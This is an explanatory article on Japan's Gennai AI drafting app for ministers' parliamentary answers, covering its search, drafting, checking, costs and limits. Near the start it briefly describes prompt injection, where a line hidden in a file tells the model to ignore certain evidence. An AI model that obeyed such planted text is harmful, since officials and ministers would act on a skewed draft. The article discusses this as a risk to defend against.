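This could matter for Diet work because the drafting app predicts follow-up questions. It can presumably do so from the subject of the first question without breaking the rule, but using years of speeches and social media posts to predict what a particular lawmaker will do would be much harder to defend. Officials have always studied the people who question their ministers, so the agency may need to explain what kinds of preparation are acceptable.

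Officials must also watch for prompt injection, in which text inside a document acts as an instruction to the model. For example, someone could hide a line in a file instructing the model to ignore certain evidence. Officials preparing answers handle many documents from outside government, so this is a practical concern even if nobody in the Diet would try it.

The agency must separate the power to develop the system from the power to operate it, require approval for changes to the live version, and keep audit records that nobody can alter. If a false statement reached a minister, these records might help investigators establish whether it came from the model or from a document an official supplied.

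### What Gennai costs

The government set aside 4.4 billion yen for the wider project in its supplementary budget for fiscal 2025. That is about 24,000 yen for each of the 180,000 users, but it also covers data collection, user support, promotional videos and apps that most of them will never use. The published total does not show what the drafting app cost to develop or what each answer costs to produce.

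Some costs rise with use because suppliers charge for both the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out. Under the Standards, officials should therefore write concise instructions, leave out unnecessary documents and choose a model no more powerful than the task requires. This is sensible for routine work, but an official who has not yet found the decisive document may not know which ones are unnecessary. Leaving out a document that turns out to matter could lead to a wrong answer, or to extra checking that outweighs the saving.

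The Digital Agency is paying for Gennai during the pilot. Ministries are to pay for their own use from April 2027, partway through the first ordinary parliamentary session with the app in full service.

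## Reading the question and finding earlier answers

Officials start by entering the lawmaker's notice into the drafting app. The question-analysis function then sets out the main points and what the lawmaker wants from the minister, according to 日本時事新聞. A notice may contain several requests, and overlooking one can lead to a follow-up question.

In a 2025 question about the database of court judgments, Katsuo Yakura raised the risks of AI errors and of their spread on social media, along with a concern that a quick response might not be possible at present. The Ministry of Justice addressed both risks in the minister's prepared answer but put the point about a quick response in a reference note. An analysis of the question that listed this point separately would at least have prompted officials to decide whether the minister should address it.

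The app can analyse only what officials give it. AIと民主主義に関する超党派勉強会 (2026), a cross-party study group on AI and democracy, complained in July that the Diet still depends on telephone and fax to share information. If a question arrives by phone or fax, someone has to type it in first and may shorten it. Some local assemblies already let their members read notices on a shared online system.

### When the notice is one vague line

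A short question can be clear. For the same sitting, the justice ministry drafted an answer to a question from Yukiko Kada of the Japan Innovation Party (法務省, 2025). In the ministry's wording, her question was a single sentence about the social background to the database bill and its purpose. Any official who had worked on the bill would have known what to write.

Suppose instead that a notice reads only "On the My Number Card". The lawmaker might mean a leak of personal data, the card's use for health insurance or the cost of issuing it, and different ministries might have to answer. The analysis function cannot extract what the lawmaker left out, but a language model may make a plausible guess. If the guess was wrong, the app would search for the wrong subject and draft a good answer to a question the lawmaker did not plan to ask. Officials might not discover the mistake until the lawmaker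 began to speak.

The app's clarification function is meant to prevent such mistakes by listing what officials should confirm about a question's purpose and background when they contact the lawmaker's office. For the vague notice above, a useful list might include which use of the card the lawmaker has in mind and whether he or she wants a figure or a promise. Officials new to Diet work would probably benefit most, since experienced colleagues already know what to ask.

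But the lawmaker may want to surprise the minister, and better questions from officials will not change that. Officials also held no meeting, in person or online, for about a third of the notices in the personnel bureau's spring 2025 survey. They can use the list by telephone, but a hurried call leaves little time for it. If the question is still unclear, they must prepare for several possible meanings. The app makes the extra drafts easier to produce, though officials still have to check each one.

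### An answer from 1981

Once officials understand the question, they look for the government's earlier answers on the subject. A new answer has to agree with past answers, the law and government policy, as the Digital Agency explained in its August presentation. If it contradicts a past answer, a lawmaker can read that exchange aloud and ask which answer is correct. The minister then has to explain the difference, correct one of the answers or ask for time.

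In January 2020 the cabinet extended the service of Hiromu Kurokawa, a senior prosecutor, beyond his retirement age under the general law on civil servants. The following month the opposition lawmaker Shiori Yamao quoted an answer from 1981, in which an official had told a lower house committee that the law's new retirement system would not apply to prosecutors. Masako Mori, the justice minister, said she did not know the details of the exchange. Three days later Prime Minister Shinzo Abe told the Diet that the government had changed its interpretation of the law.

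The answer was 39 years old, and it came from the National Personnel Authority, not the justice ministry. A division that searched only its own ministry's recent answers would have missed it. Officials who found the exchange would have known that the minister needed an explanation, though it would not have settled whether the extension was lawful.

### From an ordinary question to a summary

Officials usually look for such an exchange by searching the National Diet Library's online minutes by keyword. A developer's blog post, *Analyzing Japanese Diet Members Using the National Diet Record Search System API*, gives an example search for up to 100 speeches containing 米高騰, a compressed phrase for soaring rice prices. A literal search for those three characters would miss a minister who said the same thing in a full sentence, with other words between them. The official has to think of alternative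 wordings, and add terms if the search returns too many results.

The search app does much of this automatically. In the Digital Agency's demonstration, it works as follows:

1. The official types a question in ordinary language, in this case whether a baby's My Number Card needs a photograph.
2. The AI produces several keywords, including "under 1 year old" as another way to say "baby", and shows them on the screen.
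3. The app searches the minutes repeatedly, using the keywords in different combinations.
4. It lists the exchanges it finds in order of relevance, with scores such as 90%.
5. It summarises the main points, here the exemption for infants under one.

An official who searched only for "baby" could miss an exchange in which both speakers used the age limit instead. Lawmakers often use everyday words where ministers use the terms in the law, so the additional keywords should help. Officials can also see the keywords and search again if an important term is missing.

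A keyword search still has advantages. It can find every use of an exact phrase, which matters when a ministry wants to know whether any minister has ever made a particular promise. It also gives the same results each time unless the minutes have changed, whereas a language model may generate different keywords for the same question.

Many retrieval systems avoid this dependence on wording. They convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then look for the passages closest to the question. The agency's demonstration shows only keyword searches, so the app may miss relevant passages if the AI does not guess the words people used in the Diet.

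The agency also suggests using the app to plan policy. In a second demonstration, an official asks about the main recent issues in public service reform. The AI searches for terms such as "public officer salary" and "personnel evaluation", and the summary lists recruitment, pay and long working hours among the issues. This result is harder to check than the one about the photograph. The keywords partly determine which issues appear important, and an official unfamiliar with the subject may not notice if one is missing.

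### How much a search finds

Specialists measure the quality of a search by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the search finds, and precision is the share of returned items that are relevant.

If the minutes contain 20 relevant exchanges about babies' cards and a search for one word returns ten results, eight of them relevant, the search has 80 percent precision but only 40 percent recall. A broader search that returns 40 results, 18 of them relevant, has 90 percent recall but only 45 percent precision. Ranking the results makes the broader search practical, because the official can start with the best matches.

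For Diet answers, recall usually matters more than precision, because a missing result can embarrass the minister, while an irrelevant one only wastes a minute of an official's time. If each of the 1,585 notices in the personnel bureau's spring 2026 survey required one important past exchange, and the app found it 95 percent of the time, it would still miss about 79. Tired officials searching by keyword miss exchanges too, so the useful comparison is between their results and the app's on the same questions.

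The agency does not appear to have published either measure for the search app. Research on similar tools offers some guidance on how to test it. *Applying Generative AI to Drafting of Governmental Answers for Debate* (Harada, 2024) is a case study of Diet debates about North Korea from 2003 to 2005 that used the older model gpt-3.5-turbo. Past debates suit such a test because researchers can compare the AI's work with what the government said.

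In fiscal 2025 the government also tested and developed four AI tools for officials who draft laws, as described in デジタル庁's *令和7年度「法制事務における生成AIの活用等に関する技術検証」報告* (2026). One is a chatbot that searches the manuals on legislative drafting, which officials had found too long to consult quickly. Such a tool is comparatively easy to test, because an expert can point to the passage it should have found. A tool that searches Diet minutes is harder to test, because a superseded answer stays in the record beside the one that replaced it.

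Testers could use old answer sheets to check the app's searches, because officials sometimes attach the material they relied on. The sheet for Kada's question includes resolutions that the judicial affairs committees of both houses passed in April and May 2022, three years before the bill reached her committee. In them, the committees asked the government and the Supreme Court to make judgments easier for the public to study. A tester could enter Kada's question and see whether the app finds the resolutions. It might miss them because it looks for questions and answers, and the resolutions are requests from the Diet.

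### How a result can mislead

A missing exchange is the hardest failure to notice, because a list of ten relevant results looks complete even if the search missed an eleventh. Officials may learn of the exchange only when a lawmaker quotes it, as Yamao did. The best way to catch the omission sooner is to search again in different words or ask a colleague who remembers the earlier debate.

An outdated answer is easier to catch, but the official has to compare its date with the latest change in the law. For example, newborn babies needed a photograph for a My Number Card until December 2024. If a minister explained that rule in 2022, the app could find the exchange and quote it correctly but still mislead the official. Apolitical describes retrieval as tying the AI's output to the current wording of a law or to a past response, but here the two conflict. Gennai's separate legal research app,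 which cites the laws it relies on, can help with the comparison.

The official minutes appear some time after a sitting, so a search of them may miss what the minister said last week. Officials can also use another Gennai app that searches stenographic records of Diet broadcasts, 日本時事新聞 reports.

A summary can also omit a qualifier. If a minister says that the government has "no plans at present" to exempt older children from the photograph, a summary might report that it will not exempt them. The next minister could then unintentionally turn a temporary position into a refusal. An official who read the original exchange would easily notice the error, but summaries are partly meant to reduce how much officials have to read.

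An official in a hurry might also misread the relevance score, taking 90% to mean that an answer is probably correct, when the score measures only how well the exchange matches the question. The 2022 answer about photographs and one given after the rule changed might both score 90%. So might an exchange in which a lawmaker stated the rule wrongly and the minister did not correct it. A contradiction between two highly ranked results is a useful warning to check who was speaking and when, but the official could miss it if the summary blends the two results into one conclusion.

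### The document library

The drafting app adds a document library where officials can register past answers and the sets of questions and answers that ministries prepare before a debate. The AI searches and organises these documents, which gives the app access to detail that public minutes lack. For a question about a childcare subsidy, a division could add last year's prepared answers, including explanations that the minister never needed to give.

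Such background can be especially useful to an official who has just joined a division, but some of it was never meant to be read out in parliament. The note to Yakura's answer, which included the concession that the available remedy was hardly quick, would help the next person writing about the database. But if the app treated the note as part of the answer, it might put the concession into the minister's text, and an official would have to notice it.

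Officials can also add a finished draft to the library, where the app can use it for later answers. This saves repeated work but can preserve mistakes. Suppose a draft gives the wrong number of families receiving the subsidy and nobody notices before it enters the library. When a similar question arrives, the app is likely to find that draft because the wording is so close, and it may copy the number. The later contradiction check could make matters worse by confirming that the new answer agrees with the old one. After a few sessions, several documents might contain the same number, all copied from one mistaken draft. To discover the error, an official would have to check the original statistics.

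A finished draft may also differ from what the minister said. Ministers change words as they speak, and some prepared answers go unused because the lawmaker runs out of time. The app stores returned drafts under the heading "past answers and prepared questions and answers", so an official could mistake an unused answer for something the government had told the Diet. Officials could check the draft against the minutes, but the minutes may not be available when the division files the draft.

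Approval documents could also help, because they may explain why a ministry made an earlier decision. Since October, Gennai has let officials build AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps. The Digital Agency suggests using these agents to search past approval documents for similar cases.

Someone has to maintain all these records by marking which answers the minister delivered, correcting errors found later, and removing or labeling texts when the law changes. The division that wrote an answer is best placed to do this, but during a Diet session its staff may already be busy with the next day's questions.

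## Writing the draft

Once officials have gathered their documents, the drafting app can write an answer using the lawmaker's question, its own analysis of the main points, and the past answers and reference material that it found or that officials supplied. 日本時事新聞 reports that the app can produce several drafts, which officials compare side by side before editing the one they prefer.

Systems of this kind can produce several drafts by varying the language model's instructions on form and tone, or by running the model more than once, because it selects among likely words partly at random.

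Several drafts can help an official who is unsure how much to say. They do little to catch errors, because they all come from the same documents and probably the same model. If three drafts give the same wrong figure for how many families receive a subsidy, a tired official may assume it is right because the drafts agree.

### The form of a ministerial answer

Ministerial answers follow a standard form. The Ministry of Justice sheet for Katsuo Yakura's question about court data is eight pages long, but the answer fills less than two. It consists of a few long sentences, each marked with a circle, with lesser points indented below. The department opens by agreeing with part of the question ("as you point out") and closes with a promise. Some sentences end in a noun, and the minister turns them into polite speech when reading them out.

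The other six pages contain supporting material, including an earlier answer by the justice minister, extracts from the Civil Code and two bills, and the name of the division head responsible. They also reproduce two answers given to a lower house committee on 11 April 2025. In one, a minister suggested that AI developers could add watermarks to AI-generated content, and in the other, an official suggested that AI systems could show the web addresses of their sources. The department left the issue of false information to government-wide policy, which kept the justice minister consistent with what colleagues had said six weeks earlier.

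Drafting these answers suits a language model with retrieval. The Diet's minutes contain decades of examples in similar language, and a routine answer mostly rearranges what the government has already said. In *Experimental AI solution in Japan parliament* (2016), a blog post about an earlier trial, a former government worker recalled that many questions were formulaic or repeated, such as how many people a new aid scheme would cover. The writer said officials could answer them from statistics, and that consistency mattered more than originality.

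The blog post draws on only two years of government experience, from about a decade before it was published. But its example is good, because an official can check a figure like that in a minute.

Because the answers follow a familiar form, a draft can also include commitments nobody intended. A model trained on thousands of answers that end with a promise to "take the necessary steps" may add that promise even if the ministry plans to do nothing. Officials may leave it in because it sounds harmless, but a lawmaker can later ask what steps the government took.

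### Who answers, where and in how much detail

日本時事新聞 reports that officials can register what the app calls an "answer policy" (答弁方針) for the answerer's post and organisation, the committee and the level of detail. The app then words its drafts to match. A division that often prepares answers for the same minister would not have to repeat its instructions each time.

The answerer's post matters because both ministers and officials answer questions in committee, and officials usually take the technical ones. Japan's Ministry of Justice (2025) prepared one such answer for the lower house's judicial affairs committee on 25 April 2025, four weeks before Yakura's question about the same bill. Rina Yoshikawa of Sanseito asked why a private body, rather than the state, would manage the database of civil judgments.

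The official's answer consists almost entirely of reasons. Someone would have to replace the names in a huge number of judgments, and private companies already had the experience and were developing the technology to do it. The state would have to pay to build the same capacity. It is also a party to some of the lawsuits, so people might doubt its fairness if it edited the judgments. The answer makes no promises and ends by citing an expert panel's report.

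By contrast, the minister's answer to Yakura on the bill ends with a promise. The answer to Yukiko Kada, who asked about the bill's background and purpose, ends with the hope that wider use of court data will benefit the public (法務省). If officials chose the wrong answerer in the app, a minister might receive a technical explanation and then face follow-up questions about name-replacement software. An official might receive a draft that promised something only a minister can promise, though both mistakes should be easy to spot.

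The amount of explanation an answer needs depends on the committee. Members of the judicial affairs committee have usually read the bill, while a minister in the Budget Committee may be speaking to a television audience that has never heard of the bill.

The question about a baby's My Number Card shows what the level of detail can change. Both drafts below are invented illustrations, not output from the app. A brief answer might read:

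> ○ A child under the age of one does not need a photograph. Children aged one and over do.

A detailed answer might read:

> ○ My Number Cards normally carry a photograph so that holders can prove their identity.
>
> ○ Since December 2024, however, cards for children under one have carried no photograph.
>
> ○ These cards remain valid until the child's fifth birthday. Children aged one and over still need a photograph.
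>
> ○ The government will continue to explain the procedure clearly to families with small children.

The brief draft contains one rule, which officials can check against the current regulations. The detailed draft adds a date, a period of validity and a promise, so it takes longer to check and gives the lawmaker more to ask about. For example, if the card is valid until the fifth birthday, the lawmaker could ask how a clinic confirms the identity of a four-year-old whose card has no photograph. Neither draft covers a child who turns one between the application and the issue of the card. An official who knows the system may be more likely to notice that gap than a newcomer.

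### What a "political judgment" mode can supply

The app also has modes that adjust the writing style, according to Jiji Press. "Policy explanation" clarifies the direction of policy, while "political judgment" reflects political considerations.

Suppose the lawmaker asks the minister to extend the exemption to children under three. In "policy explanation" mode, the app could describe the present age limit and the reasons for it. A "political judgment" draft would also have to say something about whether the limit might change. It could end in any of these ways:

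- The government has no plans at present to change the age limit.
- The government will study the age limit while listening to parents.
- The government will raise the age limit.

The app can write all three answers within minutes, but each is a different decision. Raising the limit could cost money and require new rules. Promising to study an increase would commit officials to some work, and parents might reasonably expect a result. The minister has to choose, perhaps after talking to the finance ministry or colleagues in the ruling party, and the Diet's minutes do not record those conversations.

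According to News On Japan, the agency says that officials finalise the answers and make policy decisions, and that they will not delegate judgment to AI. A "political judgment" mode is compatible with this if someone has already made the judgment and the app only helps to phrase it. For example, an official could tell the app that the minister will refuse a request for now but wants to sound sympathetic to parents. The model could then look at how earlier ministers refused similar requests and suggest wording.

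If the official gives no such instruction, the model will probably end the answer the way similar answers often end. To an official working at eleven at night, a draft promising to "study" the matter may look like a safe compromise. The division might then send it up for approval without flagging the new commitment. Senior officials might catch it, but only if they notice that the sentence is new.

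The mode could be more useful earlier in the evening, when officials could offer the minister a choice of two or three answers and explain what each would commit the government to. They would still have to check whether the app had left out a reasonable option, since people choosing from a list tend not to look beyond it.

Style is also hard to separate from policy in a Diet answer. A request to make a refusal sound warmer can turn "no plans" into "will study", which changes what the lawmaker can hold the government to.

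### From the app to a Word file

日本時事新聞 reports that officials can export the finished draft in Word format. People who don't use the app can then correct the text. For example, another ministry can change a sentence in the file and send it back.

Those changes may then exist only in the Word file. If the finance ministry replaces "will increase" with "will consider increasing", officials have to put the new wording back into the app before it checks the answer or stores it for later use. Reviewers also need to see the sources, because without them they would have to repeat the search to check the answer. The justice ministry attached its supporting texts to Yakura's answer, and an official using the app should do the same.

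Officials do not have to use the drafting app. They can prepare answers with Gennai's chat app and search tools, which may be quicker for a small correction to an old answer.

### The economy ministry's experiment

The idea is about ten years old. In December 2016 the press reported that the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry would test AI for preparing Diet answers. The blog post by the former government worker described a program that would write the documents ministers read out, but other reports suggest something more limited. In *Will Parliamentary Questions start being answered by artificial intelligence?*, the British blogger Mark Pack quoted an example from The Guardian in which a lawmaker asks about energy saving and the system gives officials the relevant data and a list of debating points from past answers. Officials would presumably still have written the answer.

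That is closer to today's search app than to the drafting app. According to GovInsider's *Japan trials AI for parliament use*, which cited the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, the government planned to start by giving the system summaries from five years of parliamentary business, and to extend AI to other parts of government if the results were good.

Five years was a short search period for this purpose. It would have covered most current policies but missed the 1981 answer about prosecutors' retirement that embarrassed the justice minister in 2020.

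In September 2017, according to the National Diet Library's catalogue, the ministry published a report it had commissioned from Nomura Research Institute, a Japanese consultancy, on applying AI to the Diet's minutes. No government-wide drafting system followed. The experiment came too early for AI to draft whole answers, because language models could not yet write a reliable page of Japanese on request.

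ChatGPT made AI drafting look possible, and in 2023 the government said it would study using generative AI to draft its answers in parliament. By 2024 it had disclosed no results, according to Harada, a former diplomat who ran his own test.

### A former diplomat's test

Takeo Harada worked on North Korean affairs in Japan's diplomatic service from January 2003 to March 2005. For his 2024 paper, he built a drafting system from gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, and LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software. The system accessed the Diet's minutes through their database's public interface. Harada gave it questions that lawmakers had asked about North Korea during his time in the post, then compared its drafts with the government's actual answers.

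He measured the similarity with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context instead of looking for identical wording. A language model first represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. The method then finds the closest match for each piece in the other text:

- Precision (P) is the average similarity between each piece of the draft and its best match in the real answer.
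- Recall (R) is the average similarity between each piece of the real answer and its best match in the draft.
- The combined score is F = 2PR / (P + R).

Harada reports that his combined scores for precision and recall stayed below 0.7. A precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.66, for example, would give a combined score of about 0.69. He also judged the drafts himself and found that they plainly could not express the fine nuances that answers on North Korea require. He attributed this partly to how generative AI works.

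The score is hard to interpret alone, and it does not mean that the drafts were almost 70 percent correct. Two Japanese texts on different subjects can get a fairly high BERTScore because they share grammar and polite expressions, and a good draft can lose points for making the same argument in different words. Reversing a policy by changing "will lift sanctions" to "will not lift sanctions" may barely affect the score. Even experienced officials would not write identical texts, so it would help to know how similar two ministers' answers to the same question usually are.

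Harada's own judgment is more informative, because he knew the subject and why the government chose its words. In 2004 Japan was negotiating with North Korea over the families of Japanese citizens whom North Korean agents had abducted. A slightly firmer or softer phrase in the Diet could have affected those talks. But one expert's opinion of drafts in his field is limited evidence. The evidence would be stronger if several former officials judged drafts and real answers without knowing which was which.

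North Korea was also an unusually difficult subject. The result is a good reason to be careful with answers about diplomacy, but it doesn't show much about whether a model can explain a childcare subsidy.

### What better models change

The models have improved greatly since that test. The original gpt-3.5-turbo could handle only about 4,000 tokens, or pieces of words, at a time, including the instructions, source documents and reply. The eight pages prepared for Yakura's question would have used up most or all of that. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models the Digital Agency offers in Gennai's chat app, can take in hundreds of pages at once. It also writes better Japanese and follows detailed instructions about tone more closely.

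Some of the weaknesses Harada found are therefore probably smaller now. A current model could search every public answer on North Korea from the previous year and pick out the phrase ministers always used and the one they avoided. It would still have no way to find the reason if that was in a confidential cable, or to detect that the government had decided that morning to change the phrase.

Repeating his test with a current model would help show how much of the problem came from gpt-3.5-turbo and how much from missing information. For each question, the testers would have to hide all later minutes from the system. Otherwise it might find the real answer and copy it, scoring very well without drafting anything itself. Even then, a model might remember the answer from its training, so recent questions would make a fairer test.

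### Which questions suit the app

The app should do best where the government has a settled position and the relevant facts are in documents it can read.

| Question | What the app can work from | What officials must add |
|---|---|---|
| How many people receive this benefit? | Published statistics | The latest figure and its date |
| What is the purpose of this bill? | The bill and its explanatory papers | Any changes since those papers |
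| Does the government still hold its 2019 view? | The 2019 exchange | Confirmation that policy is the same |
| What is the government doing about last night's earthquake? | Answers about earlier earthquakes | Nearly all the facts |
| Will the minister raise the subsidy next year? | Earlier promises and refusals | The minister's decision |
| What will Japan offer in next week's talks? | Public statements | How much to reveal |

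Matsumoto's answer in May about the use of Gennai belongs near the top of this list because his own agency runs the platform and collects the figures on its use. Digital Today reported that he had drafted the answer with Gennai. Kada's question about the court database also belongs near the top, because the ministry had already explained the bill's purpose when introducing it.

After an earthquake, the app could still provide a sensible outline from earlier disasters, starting with condolences and moving on to rescue work and support for evacuees. But a detail from an earlier disaster, such as the number of troops the government sent, could remain in the text. Officials would have to replace every figure and then update it before the minister speaks, since the number of casualties may change overnight. They might make fewer factual errors if they wrote the answer from scratch, even if it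 took longer.

Answers about negotiations are even harder to draft with AI, because officials may be unable to enter the government's position into Gennai. The answer may also be deliberately vague, and a model asked to make it clearer could remove ambiguity that the negotiators wanted.

A routine question can also become political quickly. For years, officials might use statistics to answer a question about the price of rice, until the price doubles and the lawmaker wants to know whether the minister will release government stocks. The wording of the question may hardly change, so the app could return last year's explanation. Officials who follow the news would immediately see that it no longer answers what the lawmaker is asking.

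Past answers can mislead the app for longer after a change of government or prime minister. The minutes may contain hundreds of answers defending the old policy and only one or two announcing the new one. A model that follows the majority would draft a fluent defence of a policy the minister has just abandoned. Officials can prevent this by giving the app the new decision and telling it to disregard the older answers, but they have to remember to do so for every subject the new policy affects.

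## Checking, approving and delivering the answer

Officials must check a draft before sending it to anyone else. The Digital Agency does not guarantee the drafting app's output, so it requires them to compare the draft with the source documents themselves, 日本時事新聞 reports. They check that the facts are right, the answer is consistent with past answers and government policy, and the wording is appropriate.

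A junior official can check a figure against a published table. Checking consistency with policy is harder, because the official has to know what the ministry decided last week and what it told the Diet last year.

Comparing drafts with their sources also takes time. Suppose a division has eight drafts with ten factual claims each, and an official needs two minutes to find and read the source for each claim. The comparison would take two hours and 40 minutes, a large part of the seven hours that ministries now spend between the last question and the last finished answer. The agency describes the comparison as a general principle (原則). It is unclear from the published account whether the official who produced a draft may also be the only one to check it.

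### The contradiction check and follow-up questions

One of the app's two functions for this stage is a contradiction check, which looks for inconsistencies between the draft and the reference material or past answers. The agency does not appear to have explained how the check works. Systems of this kind usually split a text into separate claims, find passages on the same subject, and use a language model to classify each passage as supporting the claim, conflicting with it or doing neither.

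Such a check is useful because a model can compare a draft with 30 old answers in the time an official needs to read one. But it may miss an error that a language model made in the draft. If the draft is wrong because the search returned an outdated answer, the check may compare the draft with that same answer and find no conflict. If the model misread an ambiguous sentence while drafting, it may well misread the sentence again while checking.

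Using a different company's model for the check would help less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

As an invented example, suppose the app drafts 1,000 answers, 50 of which contain a factual error, and the check misses one error in five. Ten wrong answers remain. Now suppose that 30 of the 50 errors come from a misreading that the model repeats when it checks. The check misses all 30 and a fifth of the other 20, so 34 wrong answers remain. Testers who planted random errors in good drafts would find that the check misses one in five, and might expect the same in real use.

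False alarms are a problem too. If the check flagged a tenth of the 950 correct drafts, officials would see 95 false warnings and at most 40 real ones. After a few weeks, they might stop reading the warnings carefully.

The other function suggests follow-up questions. Officials already prepare for these, but the app's list could remind them of an obvious one they had missed. An official who cannot answer a suggested question may also realise that the draft left something out. But the suggestions create extra work, because each one that officials take seriously needs its own answer, and if the app drafts that answer, someone has to check it too.

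### An error in the identity card answer

Suppose that, in the earlier answer about My Number Cards, the app drops the age limit for the photograph exemption and writes this sentence, which is an invented illustration and not output from the app:

> ○ Small children do not need a photograph for a My Number Card.

Not every check would catch the mistake:

| Check | Would it catch the missing age limit? |
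|---|---|
| Contradiction check, with a source that mentions only the exemption for children under one | Perhaps not, because the two statements do not strictly conflict |
| Contradiction check, with a source that also says older children need a photograph | Probably |
| Contradiction check, with an old draft that contains the same mistake | No; the two texts agree |
| Suggested follow-up questions | Yes, if one of them asks which ages the exemption covers |
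| Official comparing the sentence with the current rule | Yes, if the official reads the age condition |
| Another ministry that deals with the cards | Probably, if it sees the draft |
| Senior official reading for policy | Only by chance |

The first row is difficult because "Children under one do not need a photograph" and "small children do not need a photograph" can both be true. A model that looks only for contradictions could therefore accept the draft. It would have to check whether the source supports everything the draft claims. Here the source supports the claim for babies but does not cover two-year-olds.

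The contradiction check should be better at finding altered dates and figures than at finding missing conditions. If the draft gave the card's expiry date as the child's tenth birthday and the source gave the fifth, the two dates could not both be right. An official with little time would therefore do well to look for missing conditions first.

### What stays with people

The agency leaves several steps to officials and ministers, 日本時事新聞 reports. Each of them can also catch mistakes that the app missed:

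- **Agreement between ministries.** Officials in another ministry may know that a rule has changed or that a promise would cost them money. They usually read for their own interests, so an error elsewhere in the answer can pass them by.
- **Approval within the ministry.** Senior officials are well placed to notice an unintended commitment, but they rarely have time to look up figures.
- **Policy judgment.** Officials decide what the government's view is and how to express it, and they refer the larger choices to the minister.
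- **Delivery.** The minister, or whoever else answers, speaks on the basis of the agreed text and takes responsibility for it.

These steps existed before the app and suited a process in which the official who wrote a sentence had normally looked up the facts in it. A senior official could ask the writer where a figure came from and get an answer. An official handling an AI draft may never have seen the source, so it is more important for the approver to ask.

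The government's advisers raised the issue before Matsumoto announced the plan. The Digital Agency's *The 3rd Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board* (2026) records a meeting on 10 March 2026 at which a member named Yoshinaga warned ministries that use AI in making policy not to base judgments on wrong information. The board's secretariat told another member that primary accountability must clearly lie with the administration. It also described software that answers emails automatically, sometimes before anyone has seen the reply, and called the risk high wherever a system works without human review. Ministries must declare such systems and assess the risk in advance.

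The drafting app is safer in this respect because it only produces text for officials to read. But how carefully they read it may differ between ministries. Each ministry has a chief AI officer who helps judge how risky a use of AI is, and another board member, Naganuma, feared that leaving too much to these officers would lead to different standards across ministries.

Ministries are also under pressure to use fewer people. The Internal Affairs Ministry, which is working with the Digital Agency on AI tools for tasks that all ministries share, said in September 2026 that it wanted to redesign such work to need as little human labour as possible. It was still planning common rules for AI in administration. For Diet answers, cutting labour conflicts with careful checking. If a ministry removed one of three readers, it would save time every night, but a mistake that reader would have caught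 might go unnoticed for months until a lawmaker found it.

### Who answers for a mistake

Article 63 of the constitution requires ministers only to attend the Diet, but the government has long accepted that it implies a duty to answer. Article 66 makes the cabinet collectively responsible to the Diet. Neither article makes an exception for a minister who relied on a bad draft, whether an official or a language model wrote it.

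Responsibility for a mistaken answer is mainly political. Ministers do not normally answer under oath, so a mistake is not perjury. The opposition can demand a correction, refuse to continue the committee's business until it gets one, or move a vote of no confidence. Inside the ministry, superiors can trace the text to the department named on the sheet, as with the Ministry of Justice answer for Katsuo Yakura.

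A case from 2018 shows that an error can get through every check. On 29 January Prime Minister Shinzo Abe told the lower house's Budget Committee that, according to health ministry data, people on flexible "discretionary" contracts worked shorter hours on average than ordinary employees. The government wanted to extend these contracts to more jobs. Critics, including the labour researcher Mitsuko Uenishi, found that the two figures were not comparable, because the ministry had asked ordinary employees about their longest day of overtime in a month but had asked people on discretionary contracts about a normal day. Abe withdrew the statement on 14 February and apologised, and the government later removed the extension from its bill.

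No AI was involved, but the case is a good test of what the app could do. The health minister had used the same comparison in the Diet in 2015, so a contradiction check would have found that the new answer agreed with the earlier one. Only someone who went back to the survey's questions could have found the fault. The agency's rule would have required this only if "source documents" meant the survey itself and not an earlier answer.

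Ministers usually correct a mistake by speaking again in the same committee, as Abe did. For a short time after the minutes appear, speakers in both houses can ask for changes to the wording, but the changes must not alter the meaning. The wrong answer therefore stays in the minutes, and the correction may appear in another day's minutes. An app that finds the answer but misses the correction could repeat the mistake years later.

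An incorrect answer still needs correcting even if staff supplied the wrong information. In December 2020 former prime minister Abe returned to the Diet to correct his statements about dinners held by his supporters' group. He had relied on what his secretaries told him. The lower house's research bureau counted 118 of his answers that did not match the facts.

### Umemura's question and Matsumoto's answer

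The fullest public description of how a minister's office checks an AI draft comes from the May 2026 upper house exchange in which Matsumoto disclosed that Gennai had drafted his answer.

Mizuho Umemura asked a general question about streamlining officials' work and also asked how far they had used AI for that day's answers, Digital Today reports. She added that answers should not fall into clichéd, formulaic language, even when officials use AI.

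Matsumoto said it was hard to put a number on AI's share of the whole process of preparing answers for a plenary sitting. Staff had checked the facts in Gennai's draft of his own answer, and he had reviewed and approved the result before delivering it.

He argued that AI could improve the language of the answers. If it reduced the total time needed, officials could spend more of that time on the content and on detailed checks. The answers would then be less formal and "more courteous and constructive".

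His reluctance to give a percentage was reasonable. An official might keep 95 percent of a draft's words and still change the policy by altering one verb, so a count of unchanged words would overstate the AI's part. But the government could have said how many of the day's answers had started as AI drafts, which is a simpler figure and closer to what Umemura had asked.

The agency's rule now requires the procedure he described, and he repeated the point about checking facts at a press conference on 2 June, according to SendTech Times' *Japan’s Gennai AI Push Tests Public-Sector Guardrails For Diet Answers*. The procedure worked in favourable conditions, since the people checking the draft ran the platform it described, and Umemura could not interrupt a weak answer in a plenary sitting.

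His argument about quality depends on what officials do with the time they save. At the March advisory board, a member, Nabatame, said that some private companies had seen the saved hours filled with other work, and the Digital Agency staff there had observed cases where AI had not shortened working hours. A ministry division that finished its drafts early might be given more to write.

### Checking at one in the morning

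Several experiments have tested whether people notice wrong answers from an AI system. None involved Japanese officials, but the results were broadly similar.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers randomly split them into two groups and gave each doctor six written cases to diagnose, with advice from a language model that they could consult or ignore. One group received sound advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors with sound advice scored about 85 percent on average, and those with flawed advice about 73 percent.

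These were qualified people working in their own field, with recent training in the risks. An official who has been in a division for three months would probably find a plausible error harder to spot. But an official can often check an answer by opening a document, while a doctor has to reason towards a diagnosis.

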